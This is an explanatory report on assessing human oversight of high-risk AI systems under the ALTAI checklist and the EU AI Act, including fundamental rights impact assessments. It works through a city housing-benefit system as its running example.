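**The form of oversight.** The team ticks whether the system has a human in the loop, on the loop or in command, and whether it is self-learning or autonomous. This is meant to establish who can intervene and when. The answer also affects how much other work the organisation has to do, because the Expert Group adds in its glossary that, other things being equal, a system needs more testing and stricter governance when people can exercise less oversight. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* suggests using controls for overruling the system, displays of how uncertain it is, and rules for escalating difficult cases as evidence of oversight. For the oversight to work, the overseer also needs enough time to use the controls.

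**Training.** The question is whether overseers have had specific training in how to exercise oversight. Learning to operate the software, for example in an afternoon with the supplier's sales team, is not enough to answer yes. Good evidence would be a record of how caseworkers performed in exercises where they had to find the mistakes in real files.

**Detection and response.** The team says whether it has set up ways to notice and deal with "undesirable adverse effects" on end-users or affected persons. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021) applies ALTAI to a system that brakes a car automatically for pedestrians, and finds that some errors are much harder to notice than others. If the system misses a pedestrian, engineers can discover this later by comparing its records with the moment the driver braked. If it brakes when no pedestrian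 is there, they need the driver to report it, for example by pressing a button. The two simplest versions of the system had no network connection, so engineers would have received neither the records nor the drivers' reports.

Similarly, a benefits office may not learn of a wrong refusal unless the applicant complains, and many do not. An address for complaints is therefore weak evidence that the office detects its errors. A stronger answer would describe regular checks of undisputed decisions and include the name of the person who must act on the results.

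The team says whether the system has a "stop button" or a procedure to abort an operation safely. For the city, safety depends mostly on what happens after the system stops. Even if the supplier can switch off the software in a minute, tenants fall behind with their rent if applications then pile up for two months. Evidence would cover who may stop the system, how the office would work without it, and when staff last practised.

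**Self-learning systems.** If the system learns while in use or acts autonomously, the team describes the special controls in place. An empty answer here is usually "not applicable". But a supplier that retrains its model twice a year creates much the same risk, because last year's error rates may no longer hold.

### From answers to recommendations

Organisations can fill in ALTAI on paper or in a free web tool, which Barry O'Sullivan and his team built at the Insight Centre for Data Analytics in Ireland. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI* explains the colour code for the questions. The team describes the system in the white questions, and its answers to the blue questions feed into a list of recommendations. In the red questions, the team grades its own compliance with the requirement.

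The grades run from 0 to 4, where 0 means measures do not exist, 1 that they are completely inadequate, 2 almost adequate, 3 adequate and 4 fully adequate. In *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies*, Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues (2023) explain the scale and note that later questions depend on earlier answers. At the end, the team gets the list of recommendations and a diagram shaped like a spider's web, with one spoke for each requirement. The results are confidential.

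Many recommendations restate the list's questions as instructions. An organisation without a stop procedure, for example, may receive the advice to "deploy a 'stop button' or procedure to safely abort an operation when needed". This is a useful reminder, but someone still has to work out what stopping would mean for the system in question. A team that carelessly answers yes to a question may also miss a recommendation it needed.

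The diagram is harder to interpret because the tool's developers have not published how the answers produce the scores. Rajamäki and colleagues state that a high score goes with a large number of recommendations, which is strange if the score shows how well a system meets the requirement. They may have misread the diagram, but users cannot check this without knowing the scoring method.

### How the rights questions left the list

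The 2019 pilot version included a "Fundamental rights" part within the first requirement. *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI* reproduces its questions. Only two were about rights: whether the organisation had carried out a fundamental rights impact assessment where a negative impact was possible, and whether it had documented trade-offs between principles and rights. The others were about influence on users' decisions, telling users that an algorithm had produced a result, and making clear that a chatbot is not a person.

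In 2020 the Expert Group kept those other topics under agency and autonomy. It moved the impact assessment to the box at the front and put a version of the trade-offs question under accountability, the last requirement. That version mentions conflicts between requirements or ethical principles, but rights appear only in the explanation above it.

The move helped because the four groups of questions give assessors some guidance on what an impact assessment should contain. In 2019 an organisation could answer that it had done one without any such guidance. But an assessor can skip the questions. Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023), in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, criticise the expert group for neither building the rights assessment into the tool nor scoring it. They note that few private companies are used to doing such assessments, and that doing badly in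 one would not change a system's ALTAI result. The city could find that its software wrongly refuses people born abroad six times as often as others, and its ALTAI diagram could still look good.

A second consequence, more important for oversight, is that none of the five oversight questions mentions a right. The closest term is "adverse effects", which could equally refer to a technical problem such as a slow computer. In the privacy section, by contrast, the Expert Group requires the team to consider the rights to privacy, data protection, and physical, mental and moral integrity. So although the introduction to the first requirement describes oversight as underpinning fundamental rights, an organisation can answer every oversight question without considering whether its overseers protect any right.

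The assessor has to connect the rights assessment to the oversight answers. One way is to write next to the oversight answers, for each risk found in the rights assessment, what sign of the harm an overseer would see and what they could do about it. For the city, an entry on non-discrimination might read: "Wrong refusals are more common among people born abroad. Caseworkers cannot see this in single files, but the benefits manager can see it in the monthly totals and can suspend the system." If the team cannot complete an entry, it has found a right that its oversight does not protect.

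### The city answers badly, then well

Everything in the middle column below could be true, and a busy team might well grade itself "adequate" on the strength of it.

| Question | A bad answer | A good answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Form of oversight | Human-in-the-loop. A caseworker approves every refusal. | Caseworkers decide all 2,000 recommended refusals, with 30 minutes for each and the power to grant the benefit. Nobody reviews the 8,000 recommended grants singly, but a manager monitors the totals. The head of housing can withdraw the system. |
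| Training | All caseworkers attended the supplier's introduction. | Caseworkers practise every year on old files, some of them wrong refusals. The files include foreign payslips and interrupted work histories. |
| Detection and response | Applicants can complain on our website. | Each month a second caseworker decides a random sample of refused applications afresh. To protect the right to non-discrimination, the manager compares errors by country of birth and must report any lasting gap to the head of housing. |
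| Stop procedure | The supplier can switch the system off within an hour. | The manager can stop the recommendations the same day without asking the supplier. Caseworkers then handle applications themselves, starting with tenants who face eviction. They practised this in March. |
| Self-learning | Not applicable. | The system does not learn in use, but the supplier retrains it twice a year. We compare error rates for each group before accepting a new version. |

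The good answers are longer, but more importantly, someone else can check them. Thirty minutes for each of 2,000 files comes to 1,000 hours a year, and an assessor can check whether the staff plan includes those hours. Suppose instead that the city has one caseworker who spends four hours a week on the review, 50 weeks a year. That makes 200 hours, or six minutes a file, but the answer "A caseworker approves every refusal" would still be true.

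If the monthly comparison keeps showing the same gap between people born abroad and everyone else, the city has a good answer to the question about detection, but it should probably stop using the system.

### Piloting and trials

More than 350 organisations and individuals took part in the 2019 piloting, according to the European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Besides the fifty interviews, there were two public questionnaires, one for technical and one for non-technical respondents. People could also share good practice on the AI Alliance, the Commission's online forum. In *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the High-Level Expert Group on AI reports that it made the list shorter and clearer, removed overlaps, and separated legal obligations from recommendations, but does not mention moving the rights questions.

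Borg and colleagues soon tried the finished list on the pedestrian braking system, a research prototype. They imagined a company that would sell it to a carmaker. They found seven of the fourteen agency questions inapplicable because the system communicates with the rest of the car and not with the driver. Those seven covered mistaking a machine for a person, simulated social contact, attachment, addiction and manipulation. All five oversight questions applied. The team classed the system as human-on-the-loop, and since nobody can abort an emergency stop once it begins, they considered it crucial to train the developers in oversight.

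They also set aside the questions on accessibility, communication with users, and society and the environment, mostly as matters for the carmaker or for society at large. This is reasonable for a parts supplier, provided that the carmaker answers them. Their reason for rejecting the question on redress is weaker. They argued that the driver remains responsible, so the system needs no built-in way to put wrong decisions right. But pedestrians and drivers behind a car that brakes for no reason are among the people most at risk, and they might need redress from a system they did not choose.

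Borg and colleagues recommended separate versions of ALTAI for different stages of development, examples for particular industries, and a better structure with less repetition. So they thought some overlaps remained after the piloting.

Rajamäki and colleagues applied the web tool to three pilot projects in health care for older people, which covered home monitoring, physical rehabilitation and cross-border health data. Two of the projects received advice to prevent over-reliance, avoid unintended effects on people's autonomy and train their overseers. Participants found the tool easy to use, but its advice was long, repetitive and hard to apply. The three projects together received 43 recommendations on diversity and fairness alone. The researchers then wrote their own shorter list, whose recommendations on agency and oversight include bringing in psychologists and social workers.

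Reviewers disagree about how useful the scores are. Radclyffe and colleagues welcomed ALTAI as a step from principles to practice, and praised it for reducing an organisation's governance to a number. They wanted more numbers, so that companies could compare themselves with their peers. They also wanted the tool to account for risk, since software that assigns aircraft seats does not need the same governance as software that flies the aircraft. Accounting for risk is a sound proposal, but peer comparison is less suitable for fundamental rights, because a company can score better than its competitors and still discriminate.

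A trial from August 2026 casts doubt on the list's scores. In *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*, Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud compared four assessments of the same product, a bought-in program that recommends second-hand goods on a Norwegian marketplace. Each of the three researchers completed one, and two senior employees of the marketplace completed the fourth together. Although the researchers had first practised on the agency and oversight questions and discussed their difficulties, the results differed widely. For transparency, one researcher's answers scored zero, the other two researchers' about 3, and the employees' about 4.

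Part of the reason was that neither the researchers nor the marketplace knew much about the inner workings of a program that another company had built, and the tool has no "don't know" option, so they guessed. Tokas and colleagues also could not trace recommendations back to particular answers, and they struggled to see what a stop button would mean for an online shop. The marketplace found the exercise thorough but "very little useful" for judging the program's quality. The researchers still valued the discussions, and they recommend ALTAI for discussion but not as a measurement.

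The trial covered a single product of moderate importance, and it cannot separate the effects of missing information from those of unclear questions or different values. But many deployers buy their systems, as the city may have done, and will know as little about them. A deployer can reduce the problem by signing a contract that requires the supplier to provide error rates and test results, and by writing "unknown" in its notes wherever it has to guess an answer in the tool.

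### Where ALTAI stands in 2026

Assessors in 2026 still use the 2020 text of ALTAI, although the Expert Group has disbanded. ALTAI is voluntary and does not guarantee that a system assessed with it meets the seven requirements. The Commission states that neither the Guidelines nor ALTAI creates legal rights or obligations towards third parties.

Saad and colleagues call ALTAI one of the most widely adopted instruments of its kind. They may be right, but outsiders can hardly count completed assessments because they are confidential. The space for users' experiences is empty in the OECD's catalogue entry, *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers continue to build on the list. *Testing the applicability of a governance checklist* adapts it for Italian universities that use AI to assess students, and repeats the criticism that ALTAI is not connected to fundamental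 rights impact assessments.

Saad and colleagues asked ten developers and data scientists from the Parkinson's project to rate the importance of ALTAI's topics as low, medium or high. Accuracy, privacy, and human agency and autonomy were among the topics in the highest band. Human oversight was in the next band, at about "medium", and effects on work and on society scored lower still. A survey of ten people from one project is weak evidence about developers in general, and it did not include patients, carers or doctors, who might have ranked oversight higher.

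The same researchers see ALTAI as practical preparation for the AI Act because several of its measures correspond to duties in the Act. The city can reuse its ALTAI answers for that preparation, as long as it checks each one against the legal text.

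## What the EU AI Act requires, and of whom

An organisation can choose who answers ALTAI's questions, or ignore them. The AI Act, which the EU published in July 2024 and amended in July 2026, assigns each duty on oversight and rights to a particular party, usually the provider or the deployer. Breaching a duty can lead to a fine. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* says binding rules are needed partly because people often cannot find out why a system produced a result. Someone who is refused a public benefit, for example, may be unable to tell whether the system treated them unfairly.

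### Which systems the duties cover

Almost all of these duties concern high-risk AI systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, sets out two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. The system may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device. Or its intended use may appear in Annex III, a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring and the marking of exams. The list also covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate who is eligible for essential public assistance benefits, which almost certainly include housing benefit for people on low incomes.

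A supplier may try to avoid the high-risk classification through Article 6(3), which exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm. The supplier makes this judgement itself, before it sells the system. One ground for exemption covers systems that do not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that this leaves a gap, because people can rely too heavily on a system that merely supports them, and the oversight rules apply only to high-risk systems.

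According to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk class on 19 May and took comments until 23 June. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary, explains that under the draft, human oversight alone does not remove a system from this class, because it changes neither the system's purpose nor its area of use. The exemption also does not cover profiling, the automated evaluation of people from their personal data. The city's supplier therefore could not avoid the rules by pointing to the caseworkers. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission promises separate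 guidelines on the duties themselves.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14 sets requirements for the provider. Its first paragraph requires a high-risk system to be designed, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. If the city's software showed only the word "refuse", caseworkers would have little to examine, and the design would probably fail this requirement.

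The second paragraph makes protecting health, safety and fundamental rights the aim of oversight, a link missing from ALTAI's oversight questions. This includes protection against misuse that the provider can reasonably foresee. A provider may intend caseworkers to read every file, but it can foresee that a busy office will confirm refusals in batches, so it should be cautious about adding a button that confirms them all.

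Under the third paragraph, oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider builds some measures into the system where this is technically feasible, and identifies others that the deployer can carry out. For example, the provider might build in a warning that payslips are missing and advise the city to have two caseworkers decide such cases. The provider has to identify both kinds of measure before the sale, so an assessor can start by asking for a list of them.

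The fourth paragraph contains five abilities that the system, as supplied, must give to overseers:

1. They can understand what the system does well and badly, and monitor it for faults. The caseworkers would need to know, for instance, that it often misreads foreign payslips.
2. They can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Act stresses this for systems that give people recommendations, as the city's does.
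3. They can interpret the output correctly. If the screen shows "87" beside a refusal, the caseworker must be able to find out whether that is a probability, a rank or something else.
4. They can decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output. The software must let a caseworker record a grant where it recommended a refusal.
5. They can intervene in the system's operation, or stop it safely with a button or a similar procedure.

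The provider must enable these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so not every overseer needs all five. For example, the city could reasonably give a manager the power to stop the whole system.

The fifth paragraph adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. If a stadium may lawfully use such a system to find banned visitors, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must each verify a match separately before staff turn anyone away because of it. The system's logs must identify the people who verified the match. The rule does not cover software that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be.

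Police, border, migration and asylum authorities do not need a second person to confirm a match if that requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. The exception removes a safeguard where mistakes may do the most harm, since a wrong match in these fields can lead to arrest or deportation, although an officer following a suspect may have no time to consult a colleague. An authority cannot grant itself the exception, so an assessor should ask which law provides it.

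### What the provider must tell the deployer

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and to supply clear instructions for use. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, and known or foreseeable circumstances in which it may endanger fundamental rights. They must also describe the oversight measures from Article 14 and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs.

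The provider must give some of the most useful information only in certain cases. It must describe performance for specific groups "when appropriate", and the system's capacity to explain its output "where applicable". The city's supplier might correctly state that the system wrongly recommends refusal in 2% of applications, without disclosing that the rate is 6% among applicants born abroad and 1% among everyone else. Group figures seem clearly appropriate for a system that decides about benefits, but the city would be wise to require them in its contract to avoid a dispute.

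### What the deployer must do

Article 26 requires the deployer to use the system according to the instructions and to choose overseers with enough competence, training, authority and support. The Act does not define these four terms. In the city, competence would include knowing the benefit rules, and training would include practice in finding the system's errors. Authority means that a caseworker can grant the benefit against the recommendation, and support surely includes enough time to read the file. These requirements resemble three of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight, but Article 26 has no equivalent of the fourth, that the overseer wants to prevent harm.

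The deployer is otherwise free to organise its staff. It must make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, and must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. An employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. A public authority may not use a system that must be registered in the EU's database of high-risk systems but is missing from it.

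The deployer must also monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the system. It must also promptly tell the supplier or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. A breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights counts as a "serious incident" if the system caused it, directly or indirectly, and the deployer must report such incidents immediately. The housing benefit manager who finds that people born abroad are wrongly refused six times as often may therefore have a legal duty to exercise human-in-command oversight by stopping the system.

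### Notice and explanation

Applicants do not choose or run the system, but the Act gives them two entitlements against the city. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people, without being asked, when an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about them. A sentence on the application form could be enough, though the Act does not specify the wording or timing.

Article 86 gives people the right to request an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. The deployer must have based the decision on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure such as water or electricity supply. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. If asked, the deployer must clearly explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements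 of the decision.

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 is not limited to decisions based solely on automated processing. An applicant can therefore request an explanation even if a caseworker carefully reviewed the refusal. A useful explanation might be that the software recommended refusal because two months of income appeared to be missing, and that a caseworker checked the bank statements and found income above the limit. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so a person who can obtain the explanation under the GDPR would rely on the GDPR instead.

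### Who owes a fundamental rights impact assessment

The Expert Group recommended that every organisation carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), but Article 27 requires one from far fewer. Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must do so when they deploy an Annex III system. So must any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

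The requirement to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) leaves out some uses with serious effects. A private company that uses software to sort job applications is using a high-risk system, but it does not have to carry out a FRIA unless it provides public services. A public hospital does not have to carry out one for a program that reads X-rays if the program is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Both still have the duties in Article 26.

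The city must complete its FRIA before it first uses the system. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, and it must update the information when something changes. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, an annotated copy of the provision, contains the six required elements:

1. the deployer's processes in which it will use the system
2. how long and how often it intends to use the system
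3. the categories of people and groups likely to be affected
4. the specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account what the provider disclosed under Article 13
5. how the deployer implements human oversight, according to the instructions for use
6. what it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and ways to complain

The fifth element legally links oversight to rights, because the deployer must describe its overseers in the same document as the harms they should prevent. But it requires only a description, so the city could satisfy its wording by writing that caseworkers review every recommended refusal, without knowing how many errors they catch. Article 27 itself also does not forbid a deployer from going ahead after a bad finding. That prohibition would have to come from elsewhere, such as the Charter or the duty to suspend a dangerous system.

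The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* (16 November 2026) announces a draft questionnaire for the FRIA and a draft notice explaining who must carry out an FRIA and when.

### What changed in July 2026

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends the AI Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy shows no changes to the wording of Articles 13, 14, 26 and 86, or to the scope and six elements of Article 27.

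The change to Article 27 concerns overlap with the data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. Previously, where that assessment already met one of the obligations, the FRIA had to complement it. Now the deployer may refer to the relevant parts or copy them into the FRIA, and the Commission's questionnaire must allow for this. Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* lists the change among the reforms that directly affect providers and deployers. The change saves some duplicate work, but an assessment written about personal data may not cover, say, children who lose their home, and the city would still have to add that.

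The legislators also softened a general duty to make staff competent in AI. According to Cooley, the Commission and member states must now support providers and deployers in developing this competence. Article 26 still requires training for overseers, which is a separate duty.

The larger change is to the dates:

| Systems | Original date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as public benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
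| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

*AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing updated in October 2026, gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay.

If a supplier put a system on the market or into service before the relevant new date, the Act generally applies to it only after a significant change in its design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. This deadline appears in the rule on existing systems, so a new product launched for cities in January 2028 would probably have to comply from the start, although Cooley presents 2030 as the deadline for public-sector systems in general.

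The city may have until August 2030 to comply because its system is already running. It is unclear whether the supplier's twice-yearly retraining could count as a significant design change, which would end the grace period early. According to Cooley, the grace period also covers further copies of the same model, so another city could buy the unchanged system in 2028 without the duties applying sooner.

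It is less clear when the right to an explanation takes effect. Article 86 lies outside the chapter whose duties the legislators postponed, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. A deployer could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply in December 2027, or that its own system predates those rules. Until a court settles this, an applicant would be safer relying on the GDPR, and the city loses little by giving an explanation whether or not Article 86 applies yet.

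### Is it enough to make oversight possible?

A supplier could read Article 14 narrowly, because its wording is about what overseers are able to do. A caseworker who has a working override button but never presses it is still able to override the system. Bauer (2026), who runs a compliance consultancy, supports part of this reading in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, arguing that Article 14 requires a person to be able to override the system but not to be present. But he takes that ability seriously. An authority can easily check that a company assigned and trained someone, but neither fact proves that the person could recognise a wrong output.

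Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider must do more than inform overseers about the risk. Article 14 requires effective oversight, and in their view "effective" is meaningless if nobody checks whether the measures work. They would extend this to deployers through Article 26's requirements on competence and support.

They have the better argument, though it doesn't make a supplier answerable for every careless caseworker. A workable division is for the supplier to show that trained people with a realistic amount of time can find errors using its software, and for the city to show that its own caseworkers do find them. If caseworkers have six minutes a file and miss most wrong refusals, the city can hardly claim that they have the "necessary support". If experienced caseworkers with plenty of time miss the same errors, the software's design is more likely at fault.

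Neither article sets a minimum detection rate. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, since an organisation can always argue afterwards that it chose the best option available. The city can avoid this by writing down, before launch, what result would show that its review had failed.

Compliance with the AI Act would not settle whether a decision is automated under the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier point to the *SCHUFA* ruling, under which the weight the recipient gives a score matters more than who formally makes the decision. A caseworker could have a well-designed screen, complete her training and know about automation bias, yet still follow nearly every recommendation.

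### Can the law require awareness of automation bias?

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. The Commission's draft of April 2021 already mentioned it, and the legislative record contains little explanation of why the article names this bias and no others.

Laux and Ruschemeier also criticise the Act for requiring only the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Psychologists trace this bias to tiredness, workload, training and accountability as well as to the design of the screen. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the city, as deployer, controls most of the other causes. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore consider it plausible, but not certain, that Article 26 gives deployers a similar duty wherever they control the causes.

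Awareness is also hard to prove because it is a state of mind. Courts do establish states of mind, such as criminal intent, but if a caseworker upholds one wrong refusal, that doesn't show automation bias, since she may have misread a bank statement herself. Showing a bias usually requires evidence from many decisions, and recreating the work as an experiment would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the working conditions and the records. If the logs showed that a caseworker confirmed forty refusals in twenty minutes, an expert could reasonably conclude that she had not read the files, regardless of what she knew about automation bias.

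Sometimes people disagree about which decisions were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a supplier of hiring software treats a selection as unfair if one group's success rate is below 80% of the best group's. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the selection fails the supplier's test, but an overseer may judge that a difference of one person is too small to prove unfairness. Whether the selection was wrong depends on EU discrimination law, not on the supplier's threshold. If the overseer accepted the result, a court would struggle to tell whether she had relied too much on the system or used her own judgement.

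A supplier that worries only about automation bias could also overcorrect, designing its product to encourage people to reject its output even when it is right. Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act may reflect a choice to tolerate such errors for the sake of human autonomy. This choice is fairly easy for the city to accept, because wrongly overriding a refusal usually costs money, while a family can lose its home if a refusal is wrongly followed. It would be harder to accept for a system that warns doctors about dangerous infections.

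Their remedy is for technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that providers, and ideally deployers, must keep their measures up to date. This seems more promising than trying to prove what an overseer was aware of. Shorter shifts and smaller caseloads can reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it, and an inspector can check both.

### Dividing the duties between supplier and city

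If the city bought its housing benefit system from a software company, the main duties would fall as follows once the high-risk rules apply to the system:

| Matter | Supplier | City |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors | State the expected accuracy and, when appropriate, the results for groups such as people born abroad. | Monitor the system in use and report risks to the supplier and the authority. |
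| Review of refusals | Build a screen that lets caseworkers understand and override a recommendation. | Give caseworkers the training, authority and time to do so. |
| Automation bias | Design the screen and write the instructions so that caseworkers stay aware of it. | On Laux and Ruschemeier's reading, address the causes it controls, such as workload. |
| Stopping | Provide a safe way to halt the system. | Suspend it when there is reason to think it endangers rights. |
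| Applicants | Give the city the information it needs to interpret the output. | Tell applicants about the system and explain decisions on request. |
| Rights assessment | Disclose known risks to rights. | Complete the FRIA before first use. |

The city cannot rely on this division if it becomes a provider itself. It becomes one if it has the system built and puts it into service under its own name, puts its name on an existing high-risk system, or substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk. The city also becomes a provider if it changes the purpose of an AI system that was not high-risk so that the system becomes high-risk.

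The last case could arise without anyone planning it. Suppose the benefits office buys a general-purpose chatbot for drafting letters, and a manager later has caseworkers paste in applications and ask it who is eligible. The city would probably become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties in the middle column as well as its own. The original company would normally have to help with documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. In that case, the city would have to demonstrate effective oversight of a model it knows very little about.

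## Finding which rights are at risk and how gravely

The AI Act lists what a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) must contain, but it gives no method for deciding how grave a risk to a right is. Few organisations have developed one. FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on interviews with providers, deployers and experts between summer 2024 and early 2025, and on a few focus groups and interviews with people whose rights high-risk AI may affect. None of the providers and deployers interviewed considered fundamental rights in a structured way when they assessed risks. They looked mostly at data protection, technical faults, and legal or business risks, and some also checked for bias.

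FRA gives the example of software that assesses how well children read. Its providers often failed to consider the right to education, although a child wrongly rated as a weak reader could end up in the wrong class. The interviews covered five countries (Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden) and took place before any official guidance on FRIAs existed. They cannot show how common the gap is across the EU, but it probably extends beyond the organisations interviewed.

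Specialists report similar difficulties. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026) reports that six of sixteen privacy professionals described problems when asked about FRIAs. One had carried out a FRIA using a Dutch method, but still thought that "there is no accepted methodology" and was waiting for the authorities. Another feared that assessing rights would mean "invading some other team's scope".

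### The steps of the assessment

One of the few methods that organisations have tried on real systems comes from the Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT). Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, led the group that developed it. Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues (2025), in *Model FRIA*, divide the work into planning, risk analysis and risk management. In practice an assessor takes seven steps:

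1. Describe what the organisation will use the system for, with which data and in which procedure.
2. List the people and groups whom this use may affect.
3. Match each foreseeable harm to the right it would damage.
4. Grade the risk to each right.
5. Choose measures that prevent or reduce the harm.
6. Grade each right again, taking the measures into account.
7. Record the results, and repeat the steps when the system or its surroundings change.

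The description has to be about one particular use, because the same technology can be harmless in one place and harmful in another. Mantelero and colleagues mention a program that looks for cancer in medical images. It may work well and still miss tumours if the hospital's scanner produces poor pictures. The city's description should therefore cover how the post room scans payslips, as well as the software that reads them.

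The Catalan questionnaire for this stage has four parts: the system and its data, the rights at stake and the relevant case law, the safeguards already in place, and the involvement of other people. Mantelero and colleagues do not consider it exhaustive and expect assessors to add their own questions.

The list of affected people should include more than users and applicants. In the housing case, it includes applicants' children, and partners whose income the software counts. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) approaches the subject through vulnerability and intersectionality, the way several disadvantages can combine in one person. Comparing applicants born abroad with all others could miss a problem that affects only disabled applicants born abroad, so the city should check such smaller groups where it has enough cases.

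Writing out who loses what, and how, helps an assessor match a harm to a right. "The software misreads a foreign payslip, the city refuses the benefit, and the family cannot pay its rent" is specific enough to grade, while "bias" is too vague. This example concerns at least two rights, social assistance and non-discrimination. Lasek-Markey and Hogan count 23 rights that the AI Act identifies and argue that AI can affect others too, so an assessor should start from the Charter itself.

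Many organisations would prefer to start from their data protection impact assessment, which they already know how to write. That assessment is supposed to cover other rights too, but Mantelero argues in a May 2026 guidance note that in practice it turns every question into one about data (reported in Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*).

The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, the Catalan network of data protection officers, combines a data protection impact assessment and a fundamental rights impact assessment in 64 pages. About 40 pages cover data protection and five cover fundamental rights. The rights part is short by design, but a team that works through the document in order will reach it last, when they are probably tired.

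### Grading likelihood and severity

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that "probability", "severity" and "combination" are open to interpretation. Mantelero's method resolves most of this ambiguity by dividing probability and severity into two parts each.

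The guidance note, Mantelero's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026), is for researchers who apply for EU funding and for the experts who review their projects. The Commission's research department published it but does not treat it as official EU guidance. It contains the same four components as the Catalan model. Likelihood combines probability (how likely the harm is) with exposure (how much of the group it could reach). Severity combines gravity (how bad the harm is) with effort (how hard it is to overcome and undo). The assessor gives each component one of four levels, which *Model FRIA* defines roughly as follows:

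| Level | Probability | Exposure | Gravity | Effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Unlikely or very unlikely | Few or very few of the group | Minor harm | People overcome it easily, for example by correcting their details |
| Medium | May occur | Some of the group | Significant harm | They overcome it with some difficulty, such as extra costs or stress |
| High | Probably will occur | Most of the group | Serious harm | They overcome it with serious difficulty, such as financial loss or worse health |
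| Very high | Very likely to occur | Almost all of the group | Serious or even irreversible harm | They cannot overcome it, as with lasting illness or death |

The assessor then uses three tables of sixteen cells each. The first combines probability with exposure to give likelihood, and the second combines gravity with effort to give severity. The third combines likelihood with severity to give the overall risk to that right. In the first two tables, two equal levels give the same level, so medium probability and medium exposure give medium likelihood. A cell that combines two different levels shows both, such as "L/H", and its colour shows which of the four levels results.

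A scale with four levels has an advantage over one with three or five because it has no middle level for an undecided assessor to choose. Mantelero and colleagues also wanted two levels at the top of the scale, where the AI Act is strictest.

The definitions leave the assessor to choose which event to grade. Gasiola and colleagues illustrate this with a weather forecast, where a 40% chance of rain means little until one knows what event the forecaster has in mind. In the housing case, the system has a 2% chance of wrongly recommending refusal for any one applicant, which sounds "low", but a practically 100% chance of doing so for at least one applicant this year, which is "very high". Both figures are correct, so the assessor has to write down which event the grade refers to and use the same one before and after the measures.

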